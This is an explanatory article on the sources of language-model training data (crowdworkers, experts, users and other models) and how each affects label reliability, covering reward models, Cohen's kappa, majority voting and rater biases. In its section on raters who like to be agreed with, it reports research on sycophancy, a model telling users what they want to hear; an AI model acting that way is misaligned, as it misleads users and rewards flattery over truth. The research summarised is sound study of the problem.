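# Who creates training data for language models, and how the source affects reliability

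## What training data is, who makes it and how its quality is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model's output fits the training data. This data consists of text, ratings of answers, and tasks with some way of scoring the result.

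Developers get training data from paid workers, hired specialists, people who label their own writing, the users of their products, and other models. The source matters because each introduces different mistakes, and a model learns from incorrect examples as readily as from correct ones.

### The stages of training and the data each one needs

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at every point. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn largely from crawled sources and including a new collection of academic PDFs. Commercial developers disclose much less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of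 Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, gives the amount of text only as more than 10 trillion tokens.

A pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers add that behaviour in post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant or an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools). Post-training uses much less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts it at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than one percent of the pretraining text. Most paid human work goes into post-training data, because labelling trillions of tokens of pretraining text would cost too much.

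Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with an answer worth copying, and the model learns to produce that answer when given the prompt. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 "Think" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, learned from about 2.27 million demonstrations.

Demonstrations work less well where no single answer is the right one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists safety, tone and creativity among the qualities that are hard to capture in one correct response. Most people would struggle to write the ideal polite refusal but can say which of two refusals is better. Developers therefore collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers and a record of which one a rater chose. They commonly use these pairs to train a second model, called a reward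 model, to predict which answers raters will choose. In reinforcement learning, the language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning can also work without preferences. The data is then a set of tasks and a scoring method, and it need not include answers. The method may be a rubric, which is a written list of criteria (a medical rubric might give a point for naming a dangerous drug interaction), or an automatic check such as running a program's tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts the model already makes, so an earlier stage has to get it to produce something worth scoring.

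The order of stages is a convention, and developers drop or merge them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained without a reward model, because every prompt in its reinforcement learning had a clear automatic check and a reward model's noise could have dominated the training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes using an existing public reward model to improve open-ended answers, which have no such check. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in the base model's training, before post-training began. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model that learned to follow instructions in a single stage, on wholly synthetic data (data that a model has written or labelled). Two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs, could not give valid multiple-choice answers until they had a second stage. All three had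 only 600 million parameters, so the experiment shows that one stage can be enough for a small model, but not whether it can be enough for a large one.

### How a reward model learns from choices

A rater's choice records only that answer A beat answer B. The reward model has to turn many such records into a score, r, for any answer at all. The usual way is to assume that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

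The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. If the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chose B, the penalty is about 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, nearly three times as strongly.

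The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself. The formula also leaves out the raters' reasons. If raters keep choosing the longer answer because it looks thorough, the score rises with length, and reinforcement learning will then produce long answers. A mild preference that all raters share can also produce the same scores as a real split between two groups of raters. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the best fit is a one-point lead for A in either case.

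### Five sources and three jobs

Crowdworkers are people paid per task through an online platform, usually without special training in the subject. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company uses crowdworkers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A typical item contains a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer is better.

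Experts are people hired for their professional or academic knowledge of a subject. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals on data that represents real knowledge work. An item made by an expert might be a tax problem with an accountant's worked solution.

Authors can label their own writing, and researchers can label the datasets they build. In *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot users about the messages they had just sent. One message was "How to start an online business". The question was how the user felt about it, and the four options included "Excited and motivated" and "Nervous about the risks".

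Users supply data through ordinary use, for instance a conversation they rate with the thumbs-down button. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from users who send feedback or otherwise allow the company to use their data.

Models are the remaining source of training data. For Olmo 3, the model QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each of many programming problems, another model wrote tests, and the team kept the solutions that passed.

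Providers in the European Union must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the categories as public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data. There is no separate category for paid annotators' work, and OpenAI reports data from its professionals under "other sources".

An item of training data involves three jobs: writing the prompt, writing the answer and judging the answer. Different parties often do these jobs, so even a complete list of sources doesn't fully show who made an item. Some of Olmo 3's chat prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, but a model wrote the answers. Machines can also judge answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 Olmo 3 preference pairs in which the model GPT-4.1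 chose the preferred answer, and another 125,000 in which a heuristic chose it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students compare pairs of answers from an older Anthropic dataset.

| Item | Who wrote the prompt | Who wrote the answer | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 chat demonstration | A chatbot user | The model DeepSeek R1 | No rater; automatic filters only |
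| Olmo 3 programming demonstration | Compilers of existing problem sets | The model QwQ-32B | Tests written by GPT-4.1 |
| Olmo 3 preference pair | Various, including chatbot users | Models from a pool of 23 | GPT-4.1 |
| Pair in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study | A person talking to a model | A model | Two graduate students |

In the chat demonstrations, only the questions are user data, because DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers. Any bad argument in an answer therefore comes from DeepSeek R1.

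### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Most judgements of this kind come without an answer key. Developers therefore check whether independent annotators (people or models that attach a label, a rating or a correction) give the same label to the same item. The plainest measure of this inter-annotator agreement is the share of items on which they match, but two annotators will match on some items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

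kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into acceptable and unacceptable, each calls 60 acceptable, and they agree on 80. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have said "acceptable" on about 36 answers and "unacceptable" on about 16, so chance predicts 52 matches. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which means the raters achieved about 58 percent of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The correction matters most when one label dominates. If both raters call 95 of 100 answers acceptable, chance predicts about 90.5 matches, so agreement on 92 gives a kappa of only 0.16.

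Kappa for preference data tends to be well below 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave each of 720 pairs to two of their 33 students, who could choose A, B or neither. The two students made the same choice on 59 percent of pairs. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.40. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so trained raters with detailed guidelines might agree more often.

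The same students also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 5. A student's scores implied the choice they made when comparing the two answers directly in only 60 percent of pairs. So some of the apparent disagreement between people comes from how the question is asked, and replacing the people would not remove it.

### Why annotators can agree on a wrong label

Agreement between annotators shows that a labelling process is repeatable, but not that its labels are valid, meaning that they record what they are meant to record. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking task in which annotators label the claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. The right label is "false", but a careful person could easily choose "unverifiable", and two annotators who both did so would agree on the wrong label.

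Ma and colleagues tested whether agreement between labelers reflects accuracy. They asked three language models and three human experts to read chatbot conversations and guess how the users had answered 1,962 questions about their feelings. The models agreed with one another far more than the experts did, with a kappa of 0.36 against 0.12. Yet both groups matched the users' answers about equally often, on 42 to 43 percent of questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Choosing labelers by kappa alone would therefore have strongly favored the models without improving accuracy. Even when all three models gave the same answer, they were right only 50.5 percent of the time. Unanimous experts were right 63 percent of the time, but that figure is based on only 46 questions, and the experts were volunteers found through the researchers' own contacts.

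Random errors differ from annotator to annotator, so combining several annotators' labels tends to cancel them out. Combining labels does not remove systematic errors, which annotators share. Kappa can detect random errors because they lower agreement, but shared errors raise it.

Chew and colleagues split an annotator's error into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable habits, and passing conditions such as fatigue. Repeating the task on another day averages out fatigue, and hiring a varied group helps with personal habits, but neither helps much with an item that misleads nearly everyone. In their test on 500 sentence pairs, differences between items were the largest part of the variation. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, though this figure calls for some caution because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotators'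 own labelling patterns. They also defined an error as any departure from the consensus label, so they would have counted a mistake shared by all the annotators as correct.

The labelling instructions can produce a shared error too. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) report an experiment where the share of items marked as offensive language ranged from 52 to 59 percent across five designs of the same labelling task. At most one of those shares can be right, and for questions like offensiveness there may be no right answer, because two people can consistently apply different standards without either making a mistake. Averaging their labels then produces one that describes neither person's view.

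### Reliable labels and reliable models

"Reliability" has two easily confused meanings in this field. For labels, it means roughly that the same process would give the same result again. For a trained model, it describes behaviour, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how bad the consequences of failure are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) turns these into practical questions, such as whether performance holds up when the input is paraphrased or a tool breaks, and whether the system is correct when it is confident.

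High reliability of one kind does not guarantee the other. Scattered labelling mistakes may largely average out over many examples and leave a model fairly steady. If annotators all wrongly mark the coffee claim "unverifiable", their labels agree perfectly, but a model that learns from enough such labels can give the same wrong answer on every run, with full confidence. Even when the labels are correct, a model that has only seen a task worded one way may fail when a user words it differently.

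## Crowdworkers: many cheap judgements combined

Crowdworkers spend a minute or two on each item and make more mistakes than a specialist would. Researchers hire them anyway because combining several workers' answers to the same question cancels out many of their random errors. This works very well for some tasks, but it fails when the errors are systematic, and the usual quality checks often miss those errors.

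The method is still widely used. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 58 had done so to evaluate model outputs and 38 to train models, mostly through the platforms Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### From instructions to a combined label

A project starts with written instructions and a question that a stranger can answer quickly. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) recommend testing both on a small batch first, because many problems only appear once annotators start work. The organisers inspect the batch, rewrite the instructions or retrain the workers, and repeat the process until the labels are good enough.

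The wording of the question strongly affects how often crowdworkers agree. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers who gave one overall preference between two answers agreed with each other 61.65 percent of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. A clear explanation of something dangerous is helpful but unsafe, and a single overall question leaves each worker to decide which matters more.

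Organisers then screen workers. Platforms let them restrict a task to people with a good record on earlier tasks or a passing score on a short test. Organisers also hide test questions among the real ones. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a study in which each worker wrote answers to 15 instructions and to three extra ones in the same format. For the extra ones, workers had to give the number of R's in "strawberry", the pay for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour, and a dish made from eggs, tomatoes, salt and oil. Questions like these catch workers who don't read the instructions, but not workers who paste everything into a chatbot.

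Several workers then label each item independently, and the organisers combine the results. They usually average numerical ratings and choose categories by majority vote. Written answers can't be combined in either way, so using several workers helps much more with judging text than with writing it.

### What voting can and cannot fix

Suppose five workers sort answers into acceptable and unacceptable, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

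10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three workers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. A majority vote of five mediocre workers is therefore right about 84 percent of the time. Eleven workers would reach 92 percent and 21 would reach 97 percent, so each further gain takes more votes than the last.

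Voting only helps on items that most workers get right. If each worker has a 40 percent chance of answering a misleading item correctly, a majority vote of five workers is right 32 percent of the time, and adding more workers lowers that figure further.

Now suppose that the workers are still right 70 percent of the time overall, but that they all make the same mistake on 10 percent of items. The majority is wrong on those items however many people vote, so accuracy can never pass 90 percent. With five workers, the majority is right on 83 percent of items instead of 84, and with 21 workers it is right on 90 percent instead of 97. A team that buys five labels per item could therefore easily miss the problem, and buying more labels to fix it would waste money.

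### How many non-experts match an expert

The experiment in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) did much to make crowdsourcing standard practice in language research. The researchers collected ten answers per item from Mechanical Turk workers on five tasks that experts had already labelled.

Their best-known result comes from a task in which people rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers compared sets of ratings by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A single non-expert matched the experts less well than the experts matched each other, but the mean rating of four non-experts was enough, on average, to equal one expert.

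The number of workers needed varied by emotion, from two for anger, disgust and sadness to seven for joy and nine for surprise. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.71 for a single expert.

| Task | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | Correlation of 0.95 with published scores | 0.96 in an earlier study |
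| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7 percent correct | Experts agreed on 91 to 96 percent |
| Decide which of two events came first | 94 percent correct | No expert figure for this version |
| Choose the meaning of "president" in a passage | 99.4 percent correct | 98 percent for the best software of the time |

On the "president" task, the crowd's vote differed from the expert label on only one of 177 passages. That passage was about the Egyptian president, but the expert label was "head of a company", which nine of the ten workers had voted against.

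Snow and colleagues also trained simple emotion-recognition programs on the headline ratings. For five of the seven types of rating, a program trained on one non-expert rating per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest this is because every labeller, including an expert, has a personal slant. A single expert's slant affects the ratings of all 100 headlines, whereas crowd ratings mix the slants of several people.

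These results apply to the kind of task the researchers chose, which comes naturally to untrained people and is answered with a number or a choice from a short list. Four untrained people can replace an expert in judging whether a headline sounds angry, but the experiment is not evidence that they could do so in judging whether a drug dose is safe.

### Weighting the workers with the Dawid-Skene method

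A majority vote gives a careful worker and a careless one the same say. Organisers can do better if they know how each worker tends to go wrong. Suppose Ana is right 90 percent of the time, while Ben and Carl are right 60 percent of the time. Ana marks an answer acceptable, and Ben and Carl mark it unacceptable. If both labels are equally common and the three make their mistakes independently, the odds that the answer is acceptable are

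(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1.

Ana's single vote outweighs the other two, and the answer is acceptable with a probability of 80 percent.

A worker's errors can also be mostly in one direction. A lenient worker might mark 95 percent of good answers acceptable, but also 80 percent of bad ones. When this worker marks an answer acceptable, the odds that it is good rise only by a factor of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. The worker marks answers unacceptable much less often, but each such judgement multiplies the odds that the answer is bad by 0.20 / 0.05, or 4.

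To find such error patterns, organisers could test every worker on items with known answers. Snow and colleagues did this for two of their tasks, and weighting the votes raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on sentence inference and 3.4 on the order of events. Often there are no known answers, however. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates the workers' error patterns and the true labels together:

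1. Take the majority vote as a provisional label for each item.
2. For each worker, count how often they gave each possible label to items with each provisional label. This table is the worker's estimated error pattern.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label for every item, weighting each vote by that worker's table as in the example above.
4. Recount the tables using the new probabilities, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

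The method gives almost no weight to workers who click at random. It reverses the votes of workers who reliably give the opposite of the right answer, so those votes still count.

The method assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another once the true label is fixed, so it fails when they share a mistake. If nearly every worker wrongly marks a claim "unverifiable", the method treats their consensus as the truth, rates them as accurate and rates the few who got it right as less accurate. The only protection against this is a small set of items with trustworthy answers. Snow and colleagues note that a later review of similar models in medicine also stressed the need for such a set.

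In practice, few people use methods this complex. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Most of those that combined labels used majority voting, and Klie and colleagues found reports of a probabilistic method of this kind for only three datasets.

### Clues that crowdworkers leave in their writing

When crowdworkers write the data themselves, a shared habit can reveal the answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found this in SNLI, a large dataset for teaching programs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each worker read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false.

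The researchers trained a simple text classifier to guess which of the three labels a sentence had without seeing the caption. It was right 67 percent of the time, against 34 percent for always guessing the most common label. The sentence alone shouldn't be enough to tell, because "a man is asleep" is neither true nor false until you know what the photo shows.

It succeeded because the workers had taken similar shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often added "nobody" or "no", or said someone was sleeping, since sleeping contradicts almost any activity. To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write one that might be true, they tended to add a reason or purpose, which made it longer.

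Some of these habits probably came from the instructions. The example shown to workers paired the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest clues to a true sentence.

These clues are visible only across the collection as a whole. They don't make any single label wrong, so neither voting nor checking individual items would reveal them. They are also hard to remove afterwards. The researchers considered deleting the easily guessed items but saw that this would create new clues. If the false sentences containing "no" were deleted, for example, the word would appear mostly in sentences of the other two kinds. The clues also inflated test scores. The best of three leading programs scored 93 percent on the items that the classifier had guessed correctly and 73 percent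 on the rest.

Clues can also come from individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three datasets in which a few workers wrote most of the examples. One person wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A language model could recognise the most productive workers from their wording, often with high accuracy.

The researchers then tested whether a model trained on some people's questions could answer other people's. In each of five trials, they held out the questions from five OpenBookQA question writers and trained the model on everyone else's. Accuracy was between 12 and 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size. The 23-point figure is shaky because that trial had only about 44 test questions.

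To test whether those crowdworkers had simply written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive crowdworkers from OpenBookQA and a second question set, CommonsenseQA, and moved a small share of each one's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the same worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had scored lower mostly because it hadn't been trained on that worker's questions. The same step made little difference in the third dataset, MNLI, which had 380 crowdworkers and more than 400,000 examples, and was less dominated by any one worker.

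These three datasets predate chatbots, but the work remained unevenly divided in later data collection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected conversations and preferences for an early assistant. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 percent of the data.

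### Raters who trust a confident answer

Judging text avoids the problem of giveaway wording, but raters have shared habits too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers gave models the same kinds of prompt with different hidden instructions, such as to sound authoritative or to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers marked a subset of the answers themselves as a rough standard.

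| Tone of the answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 percent of answers | 12.5 percent |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3 percent | 20.3 percent |
| Assertive | 2.2 percent | 24.6 percent |

The workers missed most of the errors and also misjudged which kind of answer was wrong more often. By the researchers' count, assertive answers were wrong about twice as often as cautious ones, but the workers marked assertive answers wrong less than a third as often as cautious ones. The researchers knew what they were looking for and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but only a very large bias could reverse that pattern.

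The usual checks did not reveal a problem. All the workers had perfect approval records on Prolific. In a related experiment with the same kind of recruits, the researchers planted answers that belonged to a different prompt. The workers rated these lower more than 97 percent of the time, so they were paying attention. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

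Workers marked the planted answers as less factually accurate as well as irrelevant, even though the instructions told them to judge facts separately from the request. They seem to have seen other faults in an answer once it had made a bad impression. A refusal to answer lowered overall quality scores far more than a factual error did, so a developer who trains on those scores gets only a weak signal about truth.

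### Raters who like to be agreed with

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The rater who chose between two answers had also written the message, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs matched the rater's own, or those of the role the rater was playing.

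The researchers had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. They fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the rater's choice. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness and agreement with the user both raised that chance, and agreement was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest.

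Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) narrow this finding in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, pointing out that agreeing with a user who is right is correct. They used a model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. In 18,060 comparisons from the same Anthropic data, the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did 35.5 percent of the time and less 24.9 percent of the time, a gap of 10.6 points, and the two answers tied in the remaining comparisons.

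The gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or personal one. It was 12.5 points when little was at stake and 2.9 points when a lot was. Anthropic's crowdworkers therefore favoured agreement mostly where it was harmless or deserved. This pattern did not hold on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers. There, the gap for invalid moral and personal claims was 23.4 points.

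Raters can also favour a false answer they have no stake in. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and paired a helpful correction with a persuasive answer that endorsed the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. A well-written falsehood misleads many people in the same way, so adding similar raters gives limited protection.

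### The people behind two early assistants

Early developers differed widely in how carefully they chose raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It checked how often candidates agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, scored the replies they wrote to delicate prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The rough pass marks were 75 percent agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7.

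The contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking saves effort because one ordering of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room, so the contractors worked more like a small trained team than an anonymous crowd.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without screening, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Screening therefore did not lead to higher agreement, but OpenAI had designed it mainly to find people who were alert to harmful content, and agreement doesn't measure that.

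The labels also depended on the instructions. Contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluation. The same person could correctly prefer one answer for training and the other for evaluation, so a preference label is hard to interpret without its instructions.

Nineteen contractors answered a demographic survey. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent. About three quarters were under 35. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI gave no further demographic information for GPT-4 and later work.

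Anthropic screened workers much more lightly. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose whom to keep by reading the conversations they wrote. The researchers reasoned that people who write well and ask interesting questions probably have better judgement. They did not expect much fact-checking from workers, who often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

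Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' and found that they agreed about 63 percent of the time, a figure people sometimes misquote as the rate at which the workers agreed with one another. The comparison used about 320 items that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unusually poor. The agreement is still low, since with two answers to choose from, 63 percent corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.26.

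### When disagreement is not a mistake

An agreement rate near 73 percent could mean that every question has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 84 percent of the time. It could also mean that raters make no mistakes, but 84 percent of people prefer one answer and 16 percent prefer the other. A majority vote would remove errors in the first case, but in the second it would remove the minority's views.

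Researchers can separate careless mistakes from real disagreements by asking the same people again, since people will repeat a judgement they believe in but usually not a careless mistake. They can also record who gave each rating and check whether the same people keep disagreeing about the same subjects. Most preference datasets don't allow this because they include little or no information about the raters.

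For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to mirror the populations of Britain and the United States. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values and then talked to some of 21 language models. Two of their six conversations were about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they lived. They scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what counted as good. A code links every score to the person's profile.

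The survey shows where to expect real differences. People rated how important various qualities are in a model, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with most ratings close to the average. Reflecting the person's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. A rater who prefers a false answer to a factual question has therefore probably made a mistake by their own standards, but one who wants a different reply about abortion may not have.

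Suppose that on such a topic 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. If the developer trains a reward model on every vote, the best fit gives A a modest lead of about 0.4 points, which reflects the divided opinion. If the developer takes a majority vote first, a 60–40 split looks the same as a unanimous verdict in the data, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. The majority vote also discards how strongly raters felt and who they were. If the same 40 percent are in the minority on a thousand similar questions, the data leaves out their preference on every one.

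The Dawid-Skene method can make this worse. It cannot represent a rater who consistently and sincerely holds a different view, so it treats that rater's votes as errors and gives them less weight.

Preserving the differences between people's judgements takes more data per question and per person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Two thirds of the dataset's comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM includes only English speakers, and its participants are still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

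The project also generated candidate answers that deliberately differed from one another. Language models tend to give very similar answers to the same prompt, and if all the candidates take the same line, people who want a different one cannot show it, however the raters are chosen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no overall preference for agreement in the resulting data, with a gap of 1.5 points, and raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim. The raters, the candidate answers and the instructions all differed from Anthropic's, so it is not clear which of them explains the different result.

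## Experts: worked examples, scoring guides and test tasks

Combining crowdworkers' votes helps only when most of them can recognise the right answer. Few people without training can tell whether a tax memo misreads the law or whether two medicines are safe together, so developers pay accountants, doctors and other professionals to make and judge data on such subjects. They can notice mistakes that a crowd would miss. But they often disagree with one another, and when they write questions meant to be too hard for a model, many of the official answers can be wrong.

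### What professionals make

Dzieza (2026) reports in The Verge's *You Could Be Next* that around the start of 2025, people in the industry began to worry that training on sample replies and ratings produced models that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works. A computer can't check a financial analysis or an advertisement this way, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics for grading such work.

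Experts also write demonstrations, which the industry calls "golden outputs". Some add a reasoning trace that explains every step towards the answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

Other experts correct a model's draft, which can give a better result than writing from scratch. In September 2024, OpenAI ran early tests for HealthBench, its collection of medical conversations for testing models. The Decoder reports that doctors in these tests improved the models' answers by editing them, while answers they wrote unaided scored lowest.

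The most elaborate products are simulated workplaces. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI developers, asks teams of consultants, lawyers or bankers to act out a project at an invented firm, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team gets email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more documents, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team then uses the documents to set tasks that a model fails, and writes an ideal output and a scoring guide for each. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, whose staff spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in, according to Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

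### One item, from prompt to reward

This invented example follows the steps that Dzieza's interviewees describe. A pharmacist writes a prompt in the voice of someone who takes lithium for bipolar disorder, has hurt their back and wants to know whether a week of ibuprofen would be safe. Ibuprofen slows the body's removal of lithium, so taking ordinary doses of both can cause lithium poisoning. The pharmacist tries the prompt on the current model and keeps the prompt because the model often misses the danger.

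Next, the pharmacist writes the ideal answer, telling the person not to start ibuprofen without asking a doctor or pharmacist, explaining why, suggesting paracetamol instead and listing the symptoms of lithium poisoning. The pharmacist then breaks this answer into separate criteria and gives each one points.

A second expert reviews the item. The first draft of the rubric gave four points to any answer that "mentions the interaction with lithium". The reviewer notices that an answer could earn those points by saying there is no interaction, and rewrites the line. The table shows the finished rubric applied to this answer: "Ask your pharmacist before taking ibuprofen, because it can raise your lithium to a harmful level. Paracetamol is usually a better choice."

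| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against starting ibuprofen without asking a doctor or pharmacist | 5 | 5 |
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise lithium to a harmful level | 4 | 4 |
| Lists warning signs of lithium poisoning, such as vomiting, bad tremor or confusion | 3 | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol as a usually safer painkiller | 2 | 2 |
| Says that ibuprofen is safe at the normal dose | −6 | 0 |
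| Total | 14 | 11 |

The score is 11 / 14, or about 0.79. During reinforcement learning the model writes several answers to the prompt, and a second model usually does the marking, one criterion at a time. In a common version of the method, the developer compares each score with the average for that prompt. Say the model writes three more answers:

- One gives the warning and the reason but nothing else, and earns 9 points, or 0.64.
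- One only says to ask a pharmacist, and earns 5 points, or 0.36.
- One recommends ibuprofen and mentions paracetamol as an alternative. It earns −4 points, which the developer counts as 0.

The average of the four scores is 0.45. Training makes the two answers above that average more likely and the two below it less likely. The strongest adjustment is against the answer that recommends ibuprofen.

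If all four answers had earned the same score, none would differ from the average and the model would learn nothing from the task. This is why developers want tasks that the current model fails at least some of the time.

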